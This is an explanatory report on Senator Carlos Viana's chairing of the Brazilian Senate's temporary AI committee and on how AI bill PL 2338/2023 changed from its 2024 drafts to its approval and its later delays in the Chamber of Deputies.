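# Carlos Viana and the Brazilian Senate's AI committee, 2023–2024

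## What was the committee, and what could its chair decide?

The Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil (CTIA) was a temporary committee of the Brazilian Senate (Senado Federal). Between August 2023 and December 2024, it examined PL (*projeto de lei*, or bill) 2338/2023, which would set general rules for artificial intelligence in Brazil. Its chair was Carlos Viana, a journalist and Podemos senator for the state of Minas Gerais. At a July 2024 meeting, he also described himself as a university teacher and researcher, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

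Two other senators were at least as involved in the bill as Viana. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it and proposed the committee. Eduardo Gomes, a Liberal Party senator from Tocantins, was the rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's report and the text it votes on.

### Where the bill came from

In 2022 Pacheco set up a commission of jurists, which wrote the first draft of a single text to replace three AI bills already before the Senate. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of Brazil's highest courts, led the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes was its rapporteur. It started work on 30 March 2022 and approved its final report on 6 December, according to the founding motion reprinted in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023).

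The most important of the three was PL 21/2020, because the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had already passed it. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote the bill and Deputy Luisa Canziani steered it through the Chamber. According to the summary Gomes (2024) gave the committee in *Parecer*, it has only ten articles, mostly principles and guidelines, and leaves regulation to the existing agencies in each sector. The other two bills came from senators. PL 5051/2019, by Styvenson Valentim, would require AI systems to always be auxiliary to human decisions and hold a system's supervisor liable for damage. PL 872/2021, by Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, listed ethical foundations and duties.

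The jurists went much further, and Pacheco filed a bill based on their draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. Its 45 articles gave rights to people affected by AI systems, banned uses with "excessive" risk, put heavier duties on high-risk ones, and provided for civil liability, incident reports and administrative penalties. As Gomes fairly notes, PL 21/2020 relies on principles, while PL 2338/2023 also has binding rules.

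Gomes built his own text on Pacheco's bill and proposed to declare the others moot. This was slightly delicate for PL 21/2020, because the deputies had passed that bill and would now receive a different one. That probably explains why he kept describing his text as a synthesis of PL 21/2020 and Pacheco's bill.

### Thirteen seats and 120 days

The Senate created the CTIA on 15 August 2023 by approving Requirement 722/2023, a motion by Pacheco. The motion provided for thirteen full members and thirteen alternates, and gave them up to 120 days. It listed the four bills above and PL 5691/2019, a proposal by Valentim for a national AI policy. Pacheco also suggested in the motion that any later AI bills go to the same committee. The Senate presidency added a bill on images of dead people the day after the vote and four more bills in February 2024, then removed two of those four in June.

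No party had enough seats to carry a vote alone. The PSD, Pacheco's party, had three full seats, Podemos and the Liberal Party had two each, and six other parties had one each. Valentim and Vital do Rêgo, who had written three of the older bills, were full members. Two alternates, Marcos Rogério and Izalci Lucas, led the objections to the text in July 2024.

The party blocs controlled the committee's membership and could change it at any time. Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, the official list of members, shows that the blocs replaced three full members and two alternates between 2 December and 5 December 2024, the day of the committee's vote.

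The first meeting, on 16 August 2023, took eighteen minutes. Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut who had been science minister in the previous government, opened it. He announced that, by agreement, the candidates were Viana for chair and himself for vice-chair, and as nobody objected he declared both elected by acclamation. Viana took his place and introduced Gomes as rapporteur, also "conforme acordo", under an earlier agreement, in the words of Senado Federal's *1ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). (The list of members dates all this to 17 August, but Senado Federal's *Resultado da 1ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023) agrees with the transcript on the 16th.)

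The chair formally names the rapporteur, which may be the most consequential thing a chair does. In this case Viana announced a choice that had come out of a deal, and he did not say who had made it.

### How a bill moves through the committee

The log in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) makes it possible to follow the bill through each stage.

1. The Senate president sends the bill to the committee and the chair assigns it to a rapporteur. Gomes received PL 2338/2023 on 23 August 2023.
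2. The committee may hold public hearings, which members request and vote on. Article 93 of the Senate's rules, as the Senado Federal prints it, requires only two members to be present, and the committee can vote to do without hearings on a bill.
3. Members file amendments. The rapporteur writes a report that accepts, partly accepts or rejects each one, and may attach a substitute text, which is a full rewrite of the bill. Senators filed 198 amendments to this bill in committee.
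4. The chair puts the report on the agenda and the rapporteur reads it out. A member can then ask for review (*vista*), a pause to study it. Under article 132 the committee can allow this only once, for at most five days, and the request has to come when the rapporteur's vote becomes known. If the pause is for everyone, it is a collective review. The chair granted one on 18 June 2024, after Fabiano Contarato and Weverton asked for it.
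5. More amendments can arrive after the review. The rapporteur answers them in a supplementary report, which may change the substitute text again. Gomes filed one in July 2024 and several more in November and December.
6. The committee votes. Article 109 requires a majority of votes with a majority of members present, so at least seven of the thirteen. If most of them agree with the rapporteur, the report becomes the committee's formal opinion under article 132.
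7. The bill goes to the floor, the full Senate of 81, where senators can propose amendments once more. This last stage was quick. The committee voted on 5 December 2024 and also asked for urgent treatment, and the floor approved the substitute text on 10 December. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies.

### What the chair controlled

Viana's powers were mostly over timing and order. In the transcripts he calls meetings, gives senators the floor and cuts them short, rules on points of order, and decides whether a report on the agenda goes to a vote. He does most of this within a single hour at the meeting of 9 July 2024.

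After Viana made him register his attendance, Marcos Rogério opened the meeting with a point of order. He argued that the chair had granted a review of Gomes's revised report on 4 July, when only six members had signed in. He said that review is part of deciding on a bill, so articles 109 and 132, read together, required a quorum of seven. He wanted the review annulled until it could be granted at a meeting with a quorum.

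Viana rejected this, replying that there had been no second review. He said the collective review dated from an earlier meeting, and that on 4 July he had only allowed more time before the vote. He placed the review at the committee's 18th meeting, but the Senado Federal log records it at the 16th. The slip does not affect the ruling.

If the committee had already used its one review, as the ruling implied, article 132 gave nobody a further right to delay, and the report was ready for a vote that morning. But Viana then announced that there would be no vote. He told the senators that this was "uma decisão minha, como Presidente desta Comissão" ("my decision, as chair of this committee"). His announcement made Marcos Rogério's two motions to postpone unnecessary, so members no longer had to decide them.

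Gomes, the rapporteur, was responsible for drafting the text. Viana could propose amendments, as any member could, and had one of thirteen votes at the end. He filed two amendments in December 2023. In his June 2024 report, Gomes rejected one outright and accepted only part of the other. A chair does have some indirect leverage over the text, since a rapporteur needs the chair to call a vote.

The Senate presidency, rather than the committee, decided which bills the CTIA examined. In June 2024 the committee had to return them all for a day so that the full Senate could deal with a request to remove two.

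### The work plan and the hearings

Gomes read out a work plan on 12 September 2023. It allowed about 90 days for hearings and written comments and 15 days to write the report, and left the remaining time for debate and a vote. Its topics included definitions, foreign models of regulation, liability, bias, copyright and the use of AI in courts and public services.

Pontes asked for sessions on AI hardware and software, on strategic sectors such as health and farming, and on cybersecurity, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *2ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). He also wanted the "precautionary principle" removed from the heading on innovation, because he worried that Brazil would restrict the development of something other countries allowed and end up importing it. Gomes accepted all the changes and added the question of who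 should regulate AI. He expected this to be the first real dispute, and he already favoured strengthening the data protection authority, the ANPD. Viana put the amended plan to the members, who approved it without a count.

The committee's 120-day term would have ended in mid-December 2023, but the Senate extended it. The committee held ten hearings from 17 October to 1 November, with two hearings on each of two days. The jurists spoke first, to explain their draft, followed by universities, hospitals, regulators, software and banking associations, digital rights groups and an official from the European Commission. There were separate sessions on elections and on cybercrime. Gomes did not share a draft until almost six months after the hearings ended.

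Viana did not chair most of the hearings. Pontes said on 9 July 2024 that he had presided over most of them. Gomes said the same, and added that this was because Viana had been called on to be a prospective candidate for mayor of Belo Horizonte, the capital of Minas Gerais. Viana was in the room and did not dispute it.

The log does not record who presided at each session, so the claim rests on these two colleagues' accounts, but it is plausible. Gomes had joked about the Belo Horizonte polls at the first meeting, two months before the hearings began. Viana was also chairing another Senate committee at the time. Pontes heard most of the evidence from the chair, and in November 2023 he filed a complete alternative to Pacheco's bill.

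Counts of the committee's hearings differ. On 9 July 2024 Viana said there had been twelve. At the same meeting, Gomes first said twelve and an international seminar, then fourteen hearings with 87 presentations, plus a Senate floor debate with 16 speakers, which add up to the 103 contributions he also mentioned. The log has thirteen hearings by that date, ten in 2023 and three in the first days of July 2024, and a fourteenth only in September. Gomes may have been including the seminar or a joint session, but he did not list the hearings, so the difference cannot be settled. His remark in April 2024 that there had been more than 140 was presumably a slip.

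### The preliminary text of April 2024

Gomes presented his first draft on 24 April 2024, with Viana in the chair. He explained in Senado Federal's *15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) that it was a provisional view he was publishing so that people could criticise it, not a formal report under the Senate's rules. Because the draft contained no vote, Gomes could collect objections without triggering the five-day review under article 132.

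The draft kept the rights and the risk categories of PL 2338/2023 and added quite a lot:

- A national system of AI regulation (later known as the SIA), in which the central bank, the health regulator and other agencies would supervise AI in their own fields and one authority would coordinate them. The government wanted the ANPD in that role and Gomes was sympathetic.
- Exemptions for research that stays off the market and for free and open-source software, unless the system is high-risk.
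- A chapter on public investment in AI, and simpler rules for small and medium-sized firms.
- Stronger protection for artists, composers and journalism.
- A chapter on generative AI, with duties meant to protect "information integrity", the bill's term for a reliable and plural information environment.

Bismarck and Canziani attended and praised the effort, which was a good sign for the bill's reception in the Chamber. Alexandre Padilha, the minister in charge of the government's relations with Congress, promised a single contribution from all the ministries and asked the committee to set a calendar. Viana said that the draft was on the committee's website and that the committee would assess every suggestion individually before the final text. Gomes proposed taking comments until 8 or 9 May, and he filed the formal report on 7 June 2024.

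## What did Viana say an AI law should do?

Viana consistently wanted a law that would protect people from AI without driving developers out of Brazil, but his emphasis changed. In September 2023 he worried mostly about the developers, while by July 2024 he was mostly defending Gomes's text against business groups and opposition senators.

### From developers to rights

When the committee adopted its work plan on 12 September 2023, Viana said that he and Gomes wanted a balance. He feared that developers would feel intimidated and take their work abroad. He said the jurists had made an important contribution, but legal concerns could not override growth, and the committee now had to hear the people building the technology. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he asked for a modern law that encourages the industry, not a "legislação castradora" (a castrating one).

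Viana also trusted companies a good deal. He said developers themselves wanted to protect data and avoid discrimination, and wanted the freedom to work within their own companies' ethics. This view is closer to PL 21/2020, the deputies' short bill of principles, than to the bill his committee was mainly examining.

On 24 April 2024, when Gomes presented his preliminary text, Viana first said the law should be clear about privacy and discrimination while leaving developers free to grow. His main new point was that any such law would become outdated. Senado Federal reported him as saying that the terms in use would be different in three or five years. He compared this with environmental law, which he said always arrives late because industry has already moved on to new chemicals and products. In July he said the law might need revision within two years.

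Few of his colleagues disputed this, but they drew different conclusions. Pontes wanted a flexible risk classification that regulators could update without waiting for Congress. Gomes said on 2 July that the ideal law would change every six months, which is impossible when each change needs a vote.

Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, gave an example of the problem at the same hearing, recorded in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). One article would require developers to give a guarantee for up to ten years. AI systems can get a new version every day, so he asked which version the guarantee would cover. Paula Guedes, speaking for a coalition of digital rights groups, argued that the text would not go out of date because it provided a way to update the list of high-risk uses.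 That addresses Pontes's worry about the list, but not Meira's about duties written into the law itself. Congress would have to revise those duties regularly, as Viana had in mind, and this could be slow, since the oldest AI bill before his committee dated from 2019.

### The speech of 11 June 2024

Viana gave his fullest statement when he opened a debate on the Senate floor. The speech, in Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), is much more worried about harm than anything he had said in September. General fascination with AI, he said, had hidden its risks, and he went through several:

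- Developers had trained systems on other people's work without always taking care over sources and authorship. The author of a news report, an opinion piece or a study had a right to credit and possibly to payment.
- Deepfakes were much more dangerous than the fake news that already haunted Brazil.
- A person might struggle to get a loan because an AI system had found that relatives were in default, or to get health insurance because of a parent's illness.
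- Handing some decisions entirely to machines could, in an extreme case, end up costing human lives, as in science fiction.

He concluded that regulation should aim at the well-being of the people affected, not only at productivity, and that the "centrality of the human person" had to be preserved whatever the consequences. He also rejected Luddism, calling it an almost childish failure to understand that society needs to evolve.

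Viana listed dangers more than he proposed rules. He did not say what a bank should have to tell a rejected borrower or who should pay the journalists, and left those questions to Gomes. His other contributions that day were similar. After João Brant, the government's secretary for digital policy, raised the effect of AI on jobs, Viana said that the public education system had failed to prepare workers, and that this would be a great challenge for the current government and especially the next. He also gave a member of the National Council of Justice five extra minutes because he considered AI in the courts a main concern.

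### Brazil's own rules

By July Viana was presenting the bill as a matter of sovereignty, arguing that Brazil should write its own rules. In April he had already told the minister Alexandre Padilha that Brazilians undervalued their own laws. His example was the legislation against money laundering and terrorist financing, which he said was considered the best among developed countries.

Viana also favoured international cooperation on AI. On 11 June Rafael Zanatta, director of the research association Data Privacy Brasil, described talks at the United Nations on a global digital compact. Viana liked the idea. He had been rapporteur of Brazil's foreign exchange law and recalled that the work against money laundering had come out of a series of international agreements. He suggested that, after the vote, he and Gomes could work on taking Brazil's decisions on AI to other countries.

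Zanatta praised the text for combining risk regulation with the values of Brazil's constitution, and said the country did not have to follow either Europe or the United States. Rony Vainzof, a lawyer advising the São Paulo trade federation Fecomercio, thought the text followed the European Union's approach and was in places more prescriptive. For example, he said it applied user rights and a preliminary risk assessment to every AI system, which the European law did not.

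Vainzof meant this as a criticism, but it somewhat supports Viana's case for originality. The risk tiers are clearly close to the European ones, but some of the provisions that business most disliked were added in Brazil. An appeal to sovereignty doesn't show whether those additions were wise.

### Senators or sectors?

On 18 June 2024, the day Gomes read out his formal report, Viana was losing patience with outside interests. In Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he complained that participants in the hearings had already put forward 40 amendments, and asked what could justify another 40 or 50 on a subject that had been under discussion for a year. Marcos Rogério answered that every senator was free to file amendments. Viana accepted this, but said that if they kept coming from the same sector, something was going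 on.

In July, Viana said that senators, not economic sectors, should decide. Izalci Lucas objected that the text would harm innovation and that the committee had heard the sectors but had not taken their views into account.

Izalci Lucas's complaint has some support in the floor debate, where Marcelo Almeida, of the software companies' association Abes, said almost the same thing more politely. Almeida said the bill had grown from ten articles to 74, and he estimated that 95% of it dealt with rights, duties and obligations and only 5% with innovation and development. He told Gomes that he often did not see his contributions accepted, though he was absolutely certain that Gomes heard them.

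In the June report, Gomes accepted 16 of the first 55 amendments in full and another 13 in part, so "not heeded" is an overstatement. Business groups had also won on civil liability, where Gomes dropped a special regime for AI and referred to the existing civil and consumer codes. Almeida and Vainzof both acknowledged this. But business groups did not get the law they wanted, based on principles with few binding duties.

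The evidence on innovation is weaker on both sides because it consists of predictions about the European law, which applies to a much richer market. Vainzof cited forecasts that the law would cost 31 billion euros in compliance and could reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Guedes cited a European Commission study in which only 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk.

Viana's principle was also hard to apply because the sectors worked through senators. Laércio Oliveira, who had filed almost 30 amendments, said on 18 June that amendments were how a good idea from outside reached the rapporteur. Viana told him that all amendments were welcome, but he objected to unrelated subjects being brought in when the purpose seemed to be delay.

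### Speech, fake news and the reach of the bill

The unrelated subject he had in mind was mainly freedom of expression. Viana said on 18 June that the report "passa longe" (steers well clear) of fake news and deals only with technical questions about AI's risks, development and use. Later in the meeting he added that the bill did not restrict freedom of opinion and that any such discussion belonged in other bills. Gomes took the same position on 11 June and 2 July.

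The record supports them on criminal law. Gomes rejected an amendment to raise the penalties for defamation with synthetic content, because the bill was confined to civil matters. He also rejected a proposal to make producing inauthentic content a crime. But "steers well clear" was an overstatement, since the bill covered "information integrity" and Gomes had said in April that its duties were meant to stop fake news.

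Marcos Rogério objected more broadly that the text reached well beyond AI. On 18 June he had praised Gomes for not having fallen in love with his own report, but in July he was one of its main opponents. He had a point about the bill's breadth, since Gomes's text had sections on labour, copyright and sustainability, and amended the laws on digital education and science funding. Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist whom Gomes called a compass for the committee, had wondered on 11 June whether such subjects would fit better in a national AI strategy.

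They all concern the effects of AI, so a senator could reasonably want them in the law. Viana seems to have wanted this too, as he had spoken about copyright and jobs a week before he called the report purely technical.

The argument became more personal in July. Viana distinguished between "popular" and "populist" arguments, and on 9 July he accused the bill's critics of profiting from misinformation on social media. Marcos Rogério objected to the word "picadeiro" (circus ring). Even if Viana was right about some critics' motives, that would not answer the complaint about the bill's reach.

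### His own amendments

Viana's most important amendment conflicted with his speeches. Amendment no. 3, from December 2023, would have shortened the list of high-risk systems by removing those that assess a person's capacity for debt and limiting which biometric systems counted as high-risk. Systems off the list would have been exempt from the heavier duties, such as an assessment of the algorithm's impact. Six months later, he told the Senate that AI might deny people loans because of their relatives' debts.

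The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the bill gave people some rights against any AI system, whatever its risk. But the heavier duties are the most likely to reveal that a lender's system is judging people by their families.

Gomes accepted the part on biometrics and substantially cut the number of biometric systems on the list. He said widespread use had shown that they were generally unlikely to cause significant harm. A week earlier, Pablo Nunes, who monitors facial recognition in Brazil, had told the Senate about 17 wrongful detentions, most of them of Black people. Viana thanked Nunes and said he fully agreed with his points. However, Nunes was mainly criticizing police use, which the bill covered in a separate article.

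The report that Gomes read out on 18 June argues against Viana's amendment, saying that assessment of capacity for debt has serious consequences for people and should remain high-risk. Yet the same report rejects another amendment, no. 48, which asked for such assessment to be added to the high-risk list. On 11 June Marcos Barbosa Pinto, the finance ministry's secretary for economic reforms, had already congratulated Gomes on leaving credit analysis off the list, so the passage against Viana's amendment was probably left over from an earlier draft. Gomes warned the committee that his reading would contain formal errors.

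Viana thus got what he had asked for on credit, but his amendment may not have been the reason, since the finance ministry wanted the same thing. Barbosa Pinto's case was that Brazil differs from Europe:

- Consumer loans cost about 10% a year in Europe and about 10% a month in Brazil, so a refusal in Brazil may even protect the borrower.
- More than half of Brazil's economically active population had a negative credit score, and many of these people still received loans, often predatory ones.
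- A few banks dominated the market, and new competitors, which lack the banks' historical data, needed algorithms to compete.

Viana said regulators could add credit to the list later. He accepted that algorithms tend to discriminate by race and sex, and was open to a rule on that.

Estela Aranha, a lawyer on the UN's advisory body on AI, pressed for such a rule. She argued that apparently neutral criteria can put a whole group at a disadvantage, and that credit scoring shapes people's opportunities in life. She doubted that an assessment would keep new lenders out, because they already face high regulatory costs. She proposed leaving credit off the high-risk list but requiring lenders and credit bureaus to test their algorithms for discrimination and correct any they found, an idea she had discussed with the finance ministry. Her proposal seems to address the danger Viana raised in his speech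 better than his own amendment does.

Gomes rejected Viana's two later amendments, no. 57 on the right of petition and no. 58 on the duties of developers of general-purpose AI. The agenda Viana read out on 18 June ended at no. 56, so he must have filed both after complaining about late amendments, in an extra period that he had said he hoped would be the last. Of his three amendments, only no. 3 had any success. It asked for lighter regulation, much as Viana had in September 2023.

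## What changed in the bill between July and December?

The text the committee approved on 5 December 2024 was easier on companies than the July version and had much less to do with online content. Gomes made the changes in two rounds. On 28 November he mainly reduced developers' duties. In the first days of December he removed provisions on internet platforms and information integrity that opponents saw as a route to censorship. The risk tiers and the system of regulators stayed in the bill.

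### The starting point in July

Gomes read out the July version on 4 July, five days before Viana called off the vote on it. That version already contained some concessions. In that day's transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), he said he had revised the risk categories so that whole sectors would not fall into the stricter tier. A high-risk classification would also have to reflect how likely and serious the harm was.

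He rejected most of the 129 amendments that senators had filed by the 9 July meeting. The official summary of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 21ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), lists 41 that he accepted in full or in part. By 5 December he had accepted another 22 of the 129, so many of the later changes were requests he had first turned down.

He reversed himself, for example, on the algorithmic impact assessment, one of the main duties for high-risk systems. In July he rejected amendments on it by Pontes, Laércio Oliveira and Marcos Rogério. He argued that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny, and defended both public participation in the assessments and their publication. In December he partly accepted five of these amendments to remove what he now called excessive requirements, which he did not specify.

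### Lighter duties for developers

The biggest change on 28 November was to the preliminary assessment, a first check of a system's risks. In July it was still mandatory, and Vainzof of Fecomercio had criticised it for covering every AI system. Gomes made it a good practice that the law would encourage but not require, according to the meeting's transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). The change accommodated part of an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, who also wanted a larger role for sector regulators.

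Developers of harmless systems clearly gained, since they would have done the paperwork for nothing. Less obviously, a company that never has to check its system's risk level can more easily overlook that the system is high-risk, and so miss the heavier duties that apply only to such systems.

Gomes also dropped large scale as a criterion for high risk. Izalci Lucas had asked for this in Amendment 104, which Gomes rejected in July and then reconsidered. He argued that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy burden. This argument is weak if the criterion was about use, because a diagnostic tool can learn from millions of images and serve only one hospital. Gomes himself spoke of "scale of use" at the same meeting. Companies with very many customers gained from the change, and the people who depend on their systems probably lost some protection.

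The exemptions also grew. The April draft had already exempted research that stays off the market. The November text excluded private, non-economic use by individuals, and all research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira had proposed versions of this. The bill still covered testing in real conditions. Otherwise, a company could have tried out an unfinished system on real patients or borrowers and called it research.

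Gomes also made smaller concessions. He deleted the concept of an *encarregado*, a designated officer inside the company, so that firms could organise their own governance, and he added simpler rules for projects in the public interest. Viana thanked him for including incentives for data centres, which Viana described as his own amendment. But in December Gomes rejected free-trade zones for AI data centres because untaxed imports might harm Brazilian equipment makers.

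### The last 49 amendments

Viana and Gomes agreed to accept more amendments until 2 December, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 23ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). The number of amendments rose from 129 on 4 July to 149 on 28 November, and then to 198 about a week later.

The count shows that pressure increased sharply at the end, but there were fewer separate demands than amendments. Four of the new amendments were meant to limit the rules for general-purpose and generative AI, four more concerned the assessments, and three were for the same deletion from the high-risk list. Organised groups probably caused some of this repetition, which would fit Viana's complaint in June about amendments from the same sector.

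Gomes accepted 18 of the 49 at least in part, going by the final list in Senado Federal's *Resultado da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). The most important were about online content:

- Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas each asked him to take the AI systems of internet applications off the high-risk list, and he did.
- Marcos Rogério also objected to a criterion in article 15, which let regulators name new high-risk uses because of risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. Gomes removed it.
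- For the same reasons Gomes deleted article 31, which linked generative AI to information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information.
- He added article 77, again at Marcos Rogério's request, to prevent readings of the law that would restrict free speech.

Marcos Rogério explained his case on 5 December, in the committee's last debate on the bill (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). He said that integrity is a relative concept and asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable, precise or consistent. He feared a "ministry of truth" and thought the government had already created something like one.

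Humberto Costa, a senator from the governing Workers' Party (PT), called this an artificial disagreement. He said the bill dealt with the people who produce AI, regardless of how others used its output, and that anyone who pays an AI system to write an article should at least get true information.

Marcos Rogério's objection is a good argument against letting regulators judge whether statements are true, but a weaker one against putting a platform's system on the high-risk list, which would mainly have required assessments and record-keeping. Costa's standard is also hard to write into law, because AI models make factual errors that their developers did not intend.

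Senators disagreed about how much Gomes had removed. Marcos Rogério quoted a definition of information integrity and said it was gone. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, praised Gomes for including information integrity as a principle. Gomes's list of deletions includes only articles 15 and 31, so Randolfe was probably right that the general principle remained. Gomes also kept a related passage in article 42, on the reporting of serious incidents.

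Just before the vote, Viana said that only those who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity, even though the bill had just lost most of its provisions on the subject.

### A recommendation system under both texts

In July, the bill's high-risk list included systems that curate, recommend or distribute content on a large scale with significant automation (article 14, item XXIII). This could have covered a video platform that automatically picks the next clip for millions of Brazilians. Gomes had limited the item to systems that could pose "relevant" risks to the foundations of the law.

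If the platform's system met that test, the company would have had to carry out the high-risk duties, including automatically recording the system's operation and doing an algorithmic impact assessment. Even if the company believed its system did not meet the test, it would still have had to do the preliminary assessment.

The December text removes item XXIII and makes the preliminary assessment voluntary, so the platform starts outside the high-risk tier, whatever its size. Regulators could still add recommendation systems later, because Gomes kept the list open, but they would have to justify the decision on grounds other than information integrity, free expression, democracy or pluralism. Such a decision looks unlikely, because those are the obvious reasons to worry about what a platform recommends and because article 77 would also be in the law.

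Amendment 189 proposed to classify as high-risk the large-scale ranking and amplification of content on services open to minors. Gomes rejected it, saying that the bill already protected minors by banning AI systems designed to help produce or spread child sexual abuse material. His reason does not really address the amendment, because a feed can harm a teenager with legal videos.

Gomes justified removing item XXIII by saying that it was too generic and that its imprecision could affect important sectors and free expression. He had a point, since a company could hardly have known in advance whether its system posed a relevant risk to foundations as broad as the bill's. However, he had introduced that test himself in July, as a concession. He could have written a more precise one, but he rejected the two late amendments that would have kept or changed the item.

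### What survived

The bill kept its risk tiers and the SIA, with the ANPD as coordinator. Gomes clarified that the ANPD would directly regulate only economic activities that have no regulator of their own, which should reassure banks and health companies that already have one.

Business groups also lost some points in the last week. Gomes refused to close the high-risk list, because a fixed list would unfairly favor companies with dangerous uses that nobody had thought of. In exchange, regulators would have to give reasons when they added to the list. He rejected the late amendments on general-purpose AI, saying the governance duties in question applied only to systems with systemic risk. He also extended the obligations for general-purpose systems to generative ones, at Senator Alessandro Vieira's request.

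The new article 78 requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating and give its opinion. The article came partly from an amendment by Senator Nelsinho Trad on interactive AI. Gomes rejected the amendment on 28 November, saying specific rules could deal with the subject later. A week later he said the subject needed wider debate and offered the review clause as a partial answer.

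Viana, Gomes and Pontes had all worried that the law would quickly become outdated. *Parecer Inteligência Artificial*, an opinion on the July text by the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB), raised the same problem and recommended regulating uses of AI through general principles instead of technological standards. Article 78 would at least give Congress regular advice on what to revise.

### Workers and copyright

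The provisions on workers came from an amendment by Fabiano Contarato. In the July text, a council of regulators called the Cria would work with the labour ministry to assess how AI affects the workforce, in order to limit harm to workers. In November Gomes added support for training and credited Rogério Carvalho, another PT senator, with raising the issue that week.

In December he rejected three more amendments on the subject. He said the text contained minimum guarantees that only guided public policy, and that the government should develop the debate. By that description, the protections were fairly weak. Costa wanted workers to have a right to human review of algorithmic decisions about them, and said the text did not fully provide it. He gave the example of app workers who lose their place without knowing why. Zanatta's association, Data Privacy Brasil, supported the bill despite what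 it called setbacks for workers.

Artists did better in the December text. The July text provided for a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial of rules) on transparency and payment for copyrighted content. Gomes rejected eight amendments on copyright that month. In December he accepted one by Senator Efraim Filho and parts of seven others, to balance the interests of the sectors without unduly restricting authors' rights. He did not explain the new wording to the committee, but the senators who cared most about copyright were satisfied. Costa compared information to the iron a metal industry needs, and said AI companies should not get their raw material without paying for it or respecting authors' rights.

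Marcos Rogério agreed that AI companies were violating creators' rights, but thought an AI law was the wrong place to fix this. Brazil already has a special law on copyright, and he expected the two to conflict. He suggested a separate bill, which Congress could pass urgently at the same time. His legal concern was reasonable, but the artists would have had to give up a text that was about to pass and wait for someone to write a new one.

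### Who supported the December text

On 5 December Gomes thanked a long list of supporters, including the banking federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, broadcasters and the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He was more careful about the CNI, the national industry confederation, saying only that it had indicated "convergência" (convergence) with the text and with recommendations.

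The CNI had sought changes to the bill, and in July Gomes had named it when he called for an agreement on industrial development. In the same speech he complained about people who negotiate a point, win it and immediately look for another deal. The changes since then explain why the CNI might have softened, but it did not get everything industry wanted. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have given employers' confederations seats in the SIA, because he saw the system as a way to coordinate public bodies. He was also a rapporteur about to ask for votes when he described the CNI's position, so "convergence" does not necessarily mean full support.

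Randolfe read out names from a letter in which artists backed the report for its protection of copyright. They included the musicians Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Milton Nascimento and the actress Fernanda Torres. Gomes did not give the digital rights coalition's reasons. The coalition had lost the provisions on platforms, but the bill still had binding rights and a public database of high-risk systems, much more than PL 21/2020 offered.

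The two leading critics from July also came to accept the bill. Izalci Lucas said Gomes had accepted ten of his amendments and dealt with his worries about innovation. Marcos Rogério thought the text was largely balanced. Rodrigo Cunha, from Viana's own party, said most of his amendments had failed, but he did not oppose the vote.

The committee approved the report by a symbolic vote, with no individual votes recorded. Several senators had supported it on the understanding that they could reopen disputed points on the floor. Randolfe said he wanted to debate Marcos Rogério's two amendments on online content there.

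### The bill in the Chamber

The full Senate approved the substitute text on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee on the bill in 2025. The committee's rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba.

In early June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted the special committee to vote by 9 June and the floor by the end of the month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). On 9 June he put this off. Ribeiro was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*), and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). If the deputies change the text, it has to go back to the senators, so agreeing in advance could save a good deal of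 time.

By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the 2026 elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies as stuck in a regulatory vacuum while they adapted to the electoral court's strict demands. Rodrigo Cunha had warned the committee in 2024 that court decisions would fill any gap Congress left.

Copyright also remained unresolved. On 3 August 2026, an advisory council of Congress discussed whether AI companies should pay journalists and other producers for their material (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026).

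On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Grandi's *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (2026) reported that Motta then announced three weeks of intensive voting for December, to finish pending business and pass the 2027 budget. Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026) reported that progress was expected on the budget and on the regulation of big technology companies, which is separate from the AI bill. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the Chamber had voted on the AI bill.
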